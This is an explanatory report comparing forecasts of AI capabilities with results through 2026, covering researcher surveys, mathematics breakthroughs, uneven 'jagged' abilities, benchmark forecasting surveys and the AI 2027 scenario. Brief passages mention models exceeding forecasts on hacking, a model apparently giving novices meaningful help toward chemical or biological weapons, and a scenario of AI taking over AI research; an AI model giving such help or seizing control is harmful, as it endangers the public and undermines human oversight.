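The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 on when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which they gave this a 50% chance barely moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey put it 13 years earlier, at 2047, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

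Before then, researchers' forecasts had, if anything, been drifting later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared the answers of 49 people who were surveyed in both 2016 and 2019. As a group, they had moved their date from 2062 to 2076. The sample was too small to rule out chance, but it gives no sign that researchers expected the progress of the next few years.

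A revised forecast is weaker evidence than a resolved one, because machines do not yet outperform people at everything and the new date may also be wrong. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The median wait was 34 years when Grace and colleagues gave respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years when they gave fixed probabilities and asked for years. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. The surveys are more useful on specific tasks, where the answers can be checked sooner, and the clearest case is in mathematics.

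### Mathematics

In December 2024, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by mid-2025.

In September 2026 AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions in three dimensions, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years, and this solution appeared in less than two. The wording of the question can double such an estimate, but halving it would still have put the date around 2039. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important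 open problems.

AI progress in 2026 exceeded recent forecasts as well as old ones. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, the kind on which every model had failed in 2025. Several systems got perfect scores in July. She gave only a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, according to her *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally verified proofs or counterexamples. Readers told her that the agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the paper, so she counts the forecast as beaten only in spirit.

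In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed mathematics graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions that autumn. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The question was about careers, but respondents who had expected the AI results would have had less reason to change their minds so quickly.

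The expert panel did better than the researchers in the 2024 survey. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, though a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance for 2030 at about 20%.

However, the answer to the panel's question depends on when the Clay Institute recognises a solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and then requires general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. Recognition of the one earlier solution took seven years. A similar wait would delay recognition of the 2026 Navier–Stokes solution until after 2030, so a forecaster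 who gave a low probability could be formally right even if the solution is correct. A low forecast on this question therefore doesn't necessarily show doubt about AI's capability. The 2024 survey does not have this problem, because in these surveys a task counts as feasible once a well-resourced laboratory could get AI to do it within a year.

Some people did predict the breakthrough. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. Another company appears to have solved a Millennium problem first, but his date was only a few months early. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar prediction in July 2025, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

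### How Todd scored his own forecasts

Benjamin Todd writes about AI and sits on the expert panel. In March 2025 he published an article that argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of falling for company hype. In October 2026 he checked the article's projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He judges that about three were on track and three or four were too slow.

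He also scored the formal forecasts he had made for the panel. He had predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, which was above every group's average but less than half of the 53% he reports for 2025. He had predicted an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, about twice the typical answer, and in October that looked right. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He counts three forecasts within his stated ranges and two misses, both too slow. The forecast most likely to prove too high was for AI companies' revenue.

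Todd writes that he predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and that this was more bullish than most. But the panel's published question covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert expected 31% for 2025. His 32% fits the 2025 question much better. If he was answering that question, he missed by about nine points rather than more than sixty. This doesn't affect his 2030 forecast of 97%, which models had almost reached by September 2026.

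By Todd's account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most over 18 months, experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he says, what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. His ranking is informal and covers only a short period and a handful of questions. Some predictions, such as Musk's for 2025, still failed. Todd also has a stake in the answer, since his readers had called him credulous. But his admission that he also underestimated the pace of progress is more persuasive because he had committed to numbers in advance.

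### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames part of his error on reading a curve as a line. When a score doubles at regular intervals, a move from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. In symbols, the score after time t is

s(t) = s₀ × 2^(t/d)

where s₀ is the starting score and d is the time it takes to double. A score of 2% becomes 64% after five doublings. Someone who saw it go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points each time would have forecast 12%. Early progress on a hard test looks negligible on an ordinary chart, so this mistake is easiest to make exactly when a forecast would be most useful.

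Because a score can't exceed 100%, progress near the top is better measured by the odds, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. On FrontierMath the odds roughly tripled, from 0.23 in April 2025 to 0.69 at the end of the year. At that rate, the score would have reached about two thirds by September 2026, far above what most experts expected by then. Extrapolating the odds would therefore have removed much of the error, but not all of it, because the actual score was 94%. The rest came from faster progress, the corrected answer key, or both.

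Forecasters also expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to fade. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether it would last. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend held. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made a similar correction, although its forecasters were among the most bullish. They had assumed that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and in April 2026 Kokotajlo changed this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Over two years, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 raises the growth in the horizon from about 21-fold to 64-fold.

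When a field really has sped up, forecasters who expect the trend to slow will keep forecasting too low until they accept the new rate. Expecting a fast trend to slow is often sensible, though, and more of that caution would have improved the carbon-capture forecasts.

A model that Cotra published in 2020 shows how much one cautious assumption can distort a forecast. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI and how quickly developers would acquire it, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. She also had to account for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she assumed about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. Her main source had measured progress on an image-recognition task that was already fairly easy, and she then adjusted its figure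 downward.

Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computing power grew 3.6-fold a year in the model, when it really grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to about 600-fold and 140,000-fold. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right, but the growth rates have been measured, and Cotra's estimate of them was much too low, even though many people had thought her forecast bold.

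Many forecasters judged how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. A mathematician on the panel was "deeply skeptical of LLMs ever being able to excel at complex math", on the grounds that advanced mathematics needs conceptual creativity. Other panellists noticed that mathematics is unusually well suited to AI. Its problems and solutions can be written as text, and a computer can often check an answer, which gives developers a clear signal to train on. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

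Respondents to the 2023 survey of researchers expected that a machine would be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years and solve a Millennium problem in 27. That order would make sense for people, since far more of them can wire a house than solve such a problem. Yet machines seem to have managed the mathematics within three years, while Brooks was still waiting for his parcel-carrying robot. When Mayland was asked beforehand how his forecast might fail, he mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse.

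Distrust of company leaders probably lowered forecasts too. Mayland said the biggest factor in his Millennium forecast was whether to believe Hassabis. He gave Hassabis's statement real weight and forecast 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median. He was surprised that others had not made more of the statement. The sceptics' account of hype gives good reasons to discount what chief executives say, but someone who discounts every claim by the same amount will miss the ones based on results the company has already seen.

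### The objection that these are benchmark questions

Most of the forecasts above concern test scores, and a sceptic can accept that forecasters underestimated scores while denying that they underestimated AI. Whether this objection holds depends partly on how well test scores predict performance on useful work. If FrontierMath scores predict it poorly, the 94% was mostly a surprise about that test.

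Test records also exaggerate the size of upward surprises, because a record can only rise. When the MATH record stood at 6.9%, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 5.8 points too high, but it could be 87 points too low. Comparing misses in percentage points therefore favours the view that people underestimate AI, much as a list of expired deadlines favours the opposite view. Comparing each result with the forecaster's own probabilities avoids this problem. By that standard, the MATH and MMLU results of 2022 and the FrontierMath score of 2026 are still large surprises, while the FrontierMath score of 2025 is a small one.

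The choice of questions may matter more. A forecasting question needs a clear rule for deciding the answer, and developers can most easily train AI on tasks with clear rules. Cotra makes this point about her own list of milestones. Forecasts could be far too low on such tasks and about right on vaguer ones that nobody thought to ask about.

Open problems in mathematics answer part of the objection. They also have the advantage of clear rules, but no model can have seen the solution to an unsolved problem in its training data, and mathematicians wanted the solutions for their own sake. If the Navier–Stokes solution holds up, the researchers surveyed in 2024 were wrong by decades about a research result rather than a test score.

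Cotra's ten forecasts for 2026 are a useful check because they concerned specific tasks rather than benchmark scores. They covered video games, organising events, making short films, designing games and mathematics. For each subject she chose one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and one with a 20% chance, so she expected about five successes in all. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the Olympiad problem. It had probably made a simple visual novel and arguably produced research worthy of a leading journal. Planned Obsolescence puts progress at 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

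That is an upward surprise, but a much milder one than the mathematics results alone would suggest. Progress on short films roughly matched the forecast. Cotra was unsure whether an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party, and she thought a wedding for 100 guests was still well out of reach because agents lacked the reliability and judgement. Steinhardt's contest had a similar exception in its first year. Forecasters underestimated progress on mathematics, exam questions and video, but they overestimated how well systems would keep working when someone tried to fool them.

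## The case that both are true because AI abilities are uneven

Steinhardt's forecasters were wrong in both directions in the same year. On the third view, such mixed results are normal, because anyone who judges a model's abilities by what humans find hard will expect too much on some tasks and too little on others.

### From Moravec to the jagged frontier

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless because they draw on perhaps a billion years of animal experience, whereas abstract thought feels hard because it is new, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply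 ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but took until the 2010s to match people at marking out each cat in a photograph.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in prompting. Some consultants did 18 tasks that GPT-4 handled well, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe. In this group, those with AI completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality than those without it.

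Other consultants had to advise a company on its brands by combining a spreadsheet with interview notes, a task the researchers had designed to lie just outside GPT-4's abilities. Those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Both kinds of task were ordinary consulting work, so nothing about them showed where the AI would stop helping. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute (2026), but the results are for a model from 2023.

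Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, later popularised the term "jagged intelligence" for the same pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that developers should measure this unevenness and profile each model's strengths and weaknesses.

### How one system surprises people in both directions

People who can do a hard task can usually do easier ones. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can almost always do arithmetic. An observer who sees an AI system succeed at a hard task therefore assumes it can do easier ones, and is disappointed when it can't. Another sees it fail at an easy task, assumes it can't do harder ones, and is surprised when it does.

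Suppose a system can solve Olympiad problems and write working programs, but can't read a clock face or organise a wedding. Ana has only seen it solve an Olympiad problem, and Ben has only seen it misread a clock. Each predicts the other three results from how hard the tasks are for people.

| Task, easiest for people first | System | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a clock | Fails | Success (downward surprise) | Already seen |
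| Organise a wedding | Fails | Success (downward surprise) | Failure (correct) |
| Write a program | Succeeds | Success (correct) | Failure (upward surprise) |
| Solve an Olympiad problem | Succeeds | Already seen | Failure (upward surprise) |

Ana overestimates the system twice and Ben underestimates it twice, although both would have reasoned well about a person. Researchers would conclude that the public overestimates AI if they studied people like Ana, and underestimates it if they studied people like Ben.

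People have reasoned this way in experiments. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The model got 82% right and the people 67%, but the model's mistakes did not correlate with how hard people found a problem. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. They also lost more confidence in it when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

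Practice did not fully correct the error. In another experiment, participants decided whether to give problems to a person or to an AI. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the hard problems. After 60 decisions with feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a human manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

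Dreyfuss and Raux also found Ben's mistake outside the laboratory. They showed parents real errors by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some errors were close to a sensible answer and others were bizarre, though parents had rated both kinds equally useless. Of those who saw the bizarre errors, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the other kind. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. A developer who sees a model fail at simple tasks and concludes that it can't do something dangerous would be making the same inference.

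Better models do not necessarily make people's expectations more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 cases in which someone saw a model's answer to one question and then judged whether it would get another right. They used these to estimate how well people's expectations fitted eight models. GPT-4 fitted best for a user willing to rely on any answer that was more likely right than wrong, but worst for a user who required 99% confidence, because people had become too sure of it. The models' scores in that strict setting were close together, so GPT-4's loss of its lead matters more than the exact order.

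The participants in both studies were members of the public, not developers or professional forecasters, and they judged models that are now old. But AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake when they expected machines to wire houses before solving a Millennium Prize problem.

A test average can mislead even someone who ignores human difficulty. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it does reliably. If the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 metres, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is

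0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Users would therefore keep finding more weakness than they would expect from the average, even as models improve. But Gans assumes that progress adds pylons without concentrating them in the long gaps, so the model illustrates how unevenness could last, not that it will.

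### Why the abilities are uneven

The leading explanation is that AI improves fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a program scores each one. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, run a proof through a proof checker or test whether code works, so developers can run millions of attempts cheaply.

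Few other kinds of work can be checked so easily. Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that an AI system cannot write millions of legal arguments and get immediate, accurate feedback on which are good. The method is also wasteful, because it usually judges a long chain of reasoning only by its final answer. Karpathy compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw" in an October 2025 interview, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The waste matters less when another million attempts are easy to run.

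Developers' choice of training data also matters. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on Karpathy's explanation, gives the example of chess. GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 mainly because someone at OpenAI had added a large amount of chess data. The improvement looked like a benefit of scale, and anyone who credited scale would have expected similar jumps in games without added data.

Some weaknesses may be side effects of the strengths. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) suggests that training for coding and mathematics does not reward prose that people can easily follow. Other weaknesses come from how the models work. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick, who took part in the consultant study, writes that a major source of unevenness is that LLMs cannot remember new tasks and learn from them.

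Researchers cannot yet trace most of this unevenness inside large models. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a network on an artificial two-step task for which the experimenters knew every intermediate result the network needed. The network learned the first step unevenly, which explained part of its failures on the second. In a large model, researchers rarely know what the intermediate results should be, so calling its abilities "jagged" often describes a failure without explaining it.

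### Strengths and weaknesses in 2026

Besides solving the hardest Olympiad problem, AI systems have overcome or nearly overcome several other weaknesses of 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. According to Planned Obsolescence, a newer model, Fable, finished the similar *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. TinyFish (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, rose from 12% to 66% in about a year, while people score 72%.

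The same index found in spring 2026 that a leading model read clock faces correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Stanford's researchers said that AI could win Olympiad gold but not reliably tell the time, according to VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026).

Failures on simple tasks had become rarer by November, but the best models still sometimes failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across a family of four similar prompts.

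Much of that fall is to be expected, because a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries would get all four right about 89% of the time. The best models' errors therefore look more like occasional lapses than missing abilities. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, which fits Moravec's observation. But Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so the test can't measure how common such failures are in ordinary use.

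Poor judgement is a different kind of weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Long everyday errands remain difficult too. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best agent in a November test finished 62.5% of them.

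Lists of AI weaknesses go out of date quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) includes a chart of tasks on which people still have an advantage, but one of its AI scores dates from 2023, and according to a note on the chart, agents have since improved. Combining recent successes with old failures makes AI look more uneven than any single model is.

### Whether the view predicts anything

In its simplest form, the third view fits every outcome. If a system beats expectations, the task was one of its strengths, and if it disappoints, the task was one of its weaknesses. Narayanan makes a similar complaint about Moravec's paradox. He says nobody has tested it and it can't predict what AI will do next. He attributes its appeal to researchers ignoring the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining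 tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty seem like opposites.

This is a good objection to the claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. But the third view depends only on the weaker claim that difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for machines. Dreyfuss and Raux tested that claim using problems from a standard school test, not from a collection of famous AI failures, and found no correlation between the two kinds of difficulty. The result covers one subject and one old model, but the kind of selection Narayanan describes doesn't explain it.

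If AI abilities are strongest where work is easy to check, upward surprises should be concentrated in tasks that a computer can mark, and downward surprises in tasks that need judgement. Results against Cotra's forecasts for 2026 partly fit this pattern, since AI exceeded them by the most in mathematics and roughly matched them in organising events. She had probably allowed for some unevenness in her forecasts, which may be why none of her categories produced a clear downward surprise.

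Clock reading fits this explanation less well. A program could draw a million clock faces and grade every answer, yet models that excelled at mathematics still misread clocks. The altered images on which Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic also had checkable answers. Checkable answers seem to make fast progress possible, but developers still have to work on the task and use methods that suit it. Outsiders rarely know what developers are training for, so they can't predict which checkable tasks models will suddenly get better at. This also makes it too easy to explain away a failed prediction.

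Repeated upward surprises on tasks with no checkable answer would count against this view. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, but film is a better test because Cotra had made a forecast about it. In January she gave a 20% chance that AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a film of over ten minutes that she could not easily tell from a festival short. By August she would not have been very surprised to see one by the end of the year. If AI also began to organise weddings and write good papers earlier than forecast, checkability would no longer explain much about which way the surprises run.

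*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that several capabilities are increasingly improving together. If that continues, progress on one task will become better evidence of progress on others, and a forecaster who misjudges the overall pace will err mostly in one direction. Unevenness could also persist but matter less. Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that AI may remain worse at some tasks than at others and still do even those better than any person. Mollick replies that the frontier may be so jagged that even very capable AI never covers everything people do.

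The third view leaves open which kind of surprise is more common. A model's abilities can differ widely from one another and still beat forecasts on nearly every task, or fall short on nearly every task, because surprises depend on how those abilities compare with what people expected.

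## How the count changes with the forecaster, the scoring rule and the date

Several people have carefully counted the upward and downward surprises in AI capabilities. They disagree about which kind is more common, mostly because they measured misses differently, looked at different forecasters or checked on different dates.

### Three ways to measure a surprise

The simplest measure is how many years early or late a system reached a milestone. It works for almost any dated prediction, but unlike an early arrival, a late one can't be fully measured until it happens. Herbert Simon's deadline for machines that can do any human work passed in 1985, so that miss is more than 40 years and still growing.

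Another measure is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If one person gave it 70% and another gave it 35%, the first scores log₂(0.70/0.35) = 1 bit higher. For a numerical forecast, the equivalent is the percentile of the forecast at which the result falls. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's results should spread evenly across the percentiles, so a cluster near the top means the forecaster expects too little. This measure is the fairest because it accounts for stated uncertainty, but most people who make predictions about AI never state a probability.

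The last measure is the gap between the forecast and the result, in percentage points or in log-odds. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1−p)), so the gap between a forecast f and a result r is

gap = ln(r/(1−r)) − ln(f/(1−f))

A positive gap is an upward surprise. A rise from 50% to 60% is the same size in percentage points as a rise from 89% to 99%, but the second is much larger in log-odds. The first removes a fifth of a model's remaining failures, while the second removes ten elevenths.

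### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Starting in late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of all 421 forecasters. Four of the benchmarks have scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median forecast | Result | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real Python projects | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
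| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

Counting every item gives three upward surprises and one downward. But FrontierMath is only technically an upward surprise, and excluding every forecast that came within ten points of the result leaves two upward surprises, OSWorld and Cybench, and none downward. When Epoch AI first published its analysis, the OSWorld result was 66.3%, which was also within ten points of the forecast, so the same rule left only Cybench.

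The average gap is +6.6 points, or +0.27 in log-odds, which suggests that forecasters somewhat underestimated progress. Without Cybench, the average falls to +2.1 points, or +0.02 in log-odds, which is almost no bias. Whether the survey shows underestimation or good forecasting therefore depends on one benchmark. Epoch AI judged that the median forecasts were mostly right, except on Cybench.

Near the top of the scale, log-odds gaps depend heavily on the highest score a model can reach. Separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of the SWE-bench questions are faulty. If faults make 8% of the questions unsolvable, the highest possible score is 92%, and replacing 1−p with 0.92−p doubles the SWE-bench gap to −1.10, slightly larger than the Cybench gap. In percentage points, the SWE-bench miss is about a third of the Cybench miss whatever the ceiling is.

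The results are also less exact than they look. According to Planned Obsolescence, the Cybench figure comes from a version with 39 of the 40 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. A fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems and allows scores above 1. Forecasters expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13, but that score came from one model on five of the problems, and Epoch AI thinks stronger models might have done better.

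Forecasters' explanations help show why they missed. On Cybench, many said the test looked hard, and they did not extrapolate the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would invite scrutiny. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected companies to train hard for a prestigious test and scores to climb quickly towards 90%. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that they led to an overestimate.

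OpenAI rated its models' risk in several areas as low, medium, high or critical, and the survey also asked forecasters for the probability that each rating would rise. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Those probabilities imply about one and a half expected rises and, if the rises were independent, a 12% chance of all three. They probably weren't independent, so this is mild evidence that the forecasters' estimates were too low.

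Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help towards such weapons. Epoch AI writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. The rating may partly reflect caution, though, because OpenAI sets it, and several companies added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out the danger. Even so, the survey's largest benchmark miss was on hacking, and the only rise its forecasters thought unlikely was in weapons risk. In both cases, AI exceeded the forecasts on an ability that could do serious harm.

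### One result, different observers

Most of the survey's respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their forecasts were about right or too low on most benchmarks, even though they were the kind of people sceptics accuse of believing the hype.

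The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 31% on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, against 40% in the AI Digest survey. The experts answered several months later, when they had more evidence. The actual score of 40.7% was therefore very close to the survey's median but 0.42 higher in log-odds than the panel's. For 2030, members of the public forecast even lower scores on this benchmark than the experts did.

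Forecasters within a group also differ. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but Planned Obsolescence reports that she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate.

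Company leaders are the group most likely to expect too much, but even the size of their misses depends on the measure. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant.

People who checked the prediction disagreed about how badly it had failed. When The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade it after the six months had passed, Claude took it to cover all code, estimated that AI had written 20% to 25% of the code in production, and gave the prediction an F. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) used a more charitable reading that covered only Anthropic. Seven months after the prediction, it put AI's share of the code merged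 into the company's software at about 50%, and probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts were also counted.

A year after Amodei's prediction, Daring Fireball's writer went back to it expecting it to look laughable. *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei had not been exactly right, but that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code by then. Much of that code was for software that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI's share can rise quickly even if programmers write nearly as much by hand as before.

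On the charitable reading, Amodei's forecast missed by 40 points at seven months, or −2.2 in log-odds, twice the size of any miss in the AI Digest survey. The miss was much smaller in time, because Redwood Research expected the real wait to be 9 to 15 months. When something changes very fast, a delay of a few months produces a very large gap on any given day. The miss was smaller still in probability. Redwood Research reads "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves 35% for what happened, and estimates that a doubter would have outscored him by a little over one bit.

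Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, fourteen months after the prediction, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If the true share in May was still below 90%, even Redwood Research's range may have been slightly too optimistic. But a forecast that the share would stay at its early 2025 level would have been much further off than Amodei's. The figure measures how much Anthropic uses Claude, which is only indirect evidence of what Claude can do.

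Amodei's record fits Todd's rule of thumb that what leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen, but Elon Musk's does not. Musk originally expected AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of that year and no later than the next, according to NDTV (2026). *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (Mehta, 2026) reports that by September he expected AI to outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. His deadline had moved by two or three years in 29 months, so it was about as far away as when he started. Counting each new date as a separate prediction also turns one mistaken belief into several misses, and people who talk often will dominate the count.

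Leaders can also overstate what their systems do now. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Four months later, the company's official figure was "more than 80%". This supports the sceptics' claim that developers exaggerate, at least in informal remarks. Redwood Research had already advised readers to trust precise figures in Anthropic's official documents over offhand comments.

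### AI 2027 and the date of the check

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 and included many numerical predictions for specific dates so that others could check them. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) checked them that July, when about 13% of the time to the scenario's main breakthrough had passed, and found that AI agents were behind schedule.

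AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) assesses the group's own scenario. It estimates a pace for each prediction, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast, and puts the overall pace at about 65%.

That figure depends on how they averaged. They first grouped the predictions by category, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives higher results, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They preferred the lower figure because they considered computing power a weaker measure of progress than what companies achieve with it. That choice is reasonable if the question is about capability, but it lowers the figure by as much as 26 points.

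The grade for one prediction of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the corrected 2025 forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. The prediction therefore counts as accurate under the corrected model but as a clear overestimate under the published curve.

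The pace of progress relative to a forecast also depends on the starting score. The scenario had SWE-bench rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the actual gain was only about a fifth of the predicted gain. In the AI Digest survey, the forecast was 88%. The actual gain was 78% of the predicted gain when measured from the 55% that respondents first saw, but 56% when measured from the 71.7% that OpenAI announced for its o3 model soon afterwards.

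The predictions in *AI 2027* then looked more accurate as 2026 went on. The AI Futures Project estimated progress at about 75% of the predicted pace as of July, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. In February, OpenAI's valuation had been rising at 44% of the predicted speed, but one of the scenario's authors later told a reader of the blog Second Thoughts that it was about on trend.

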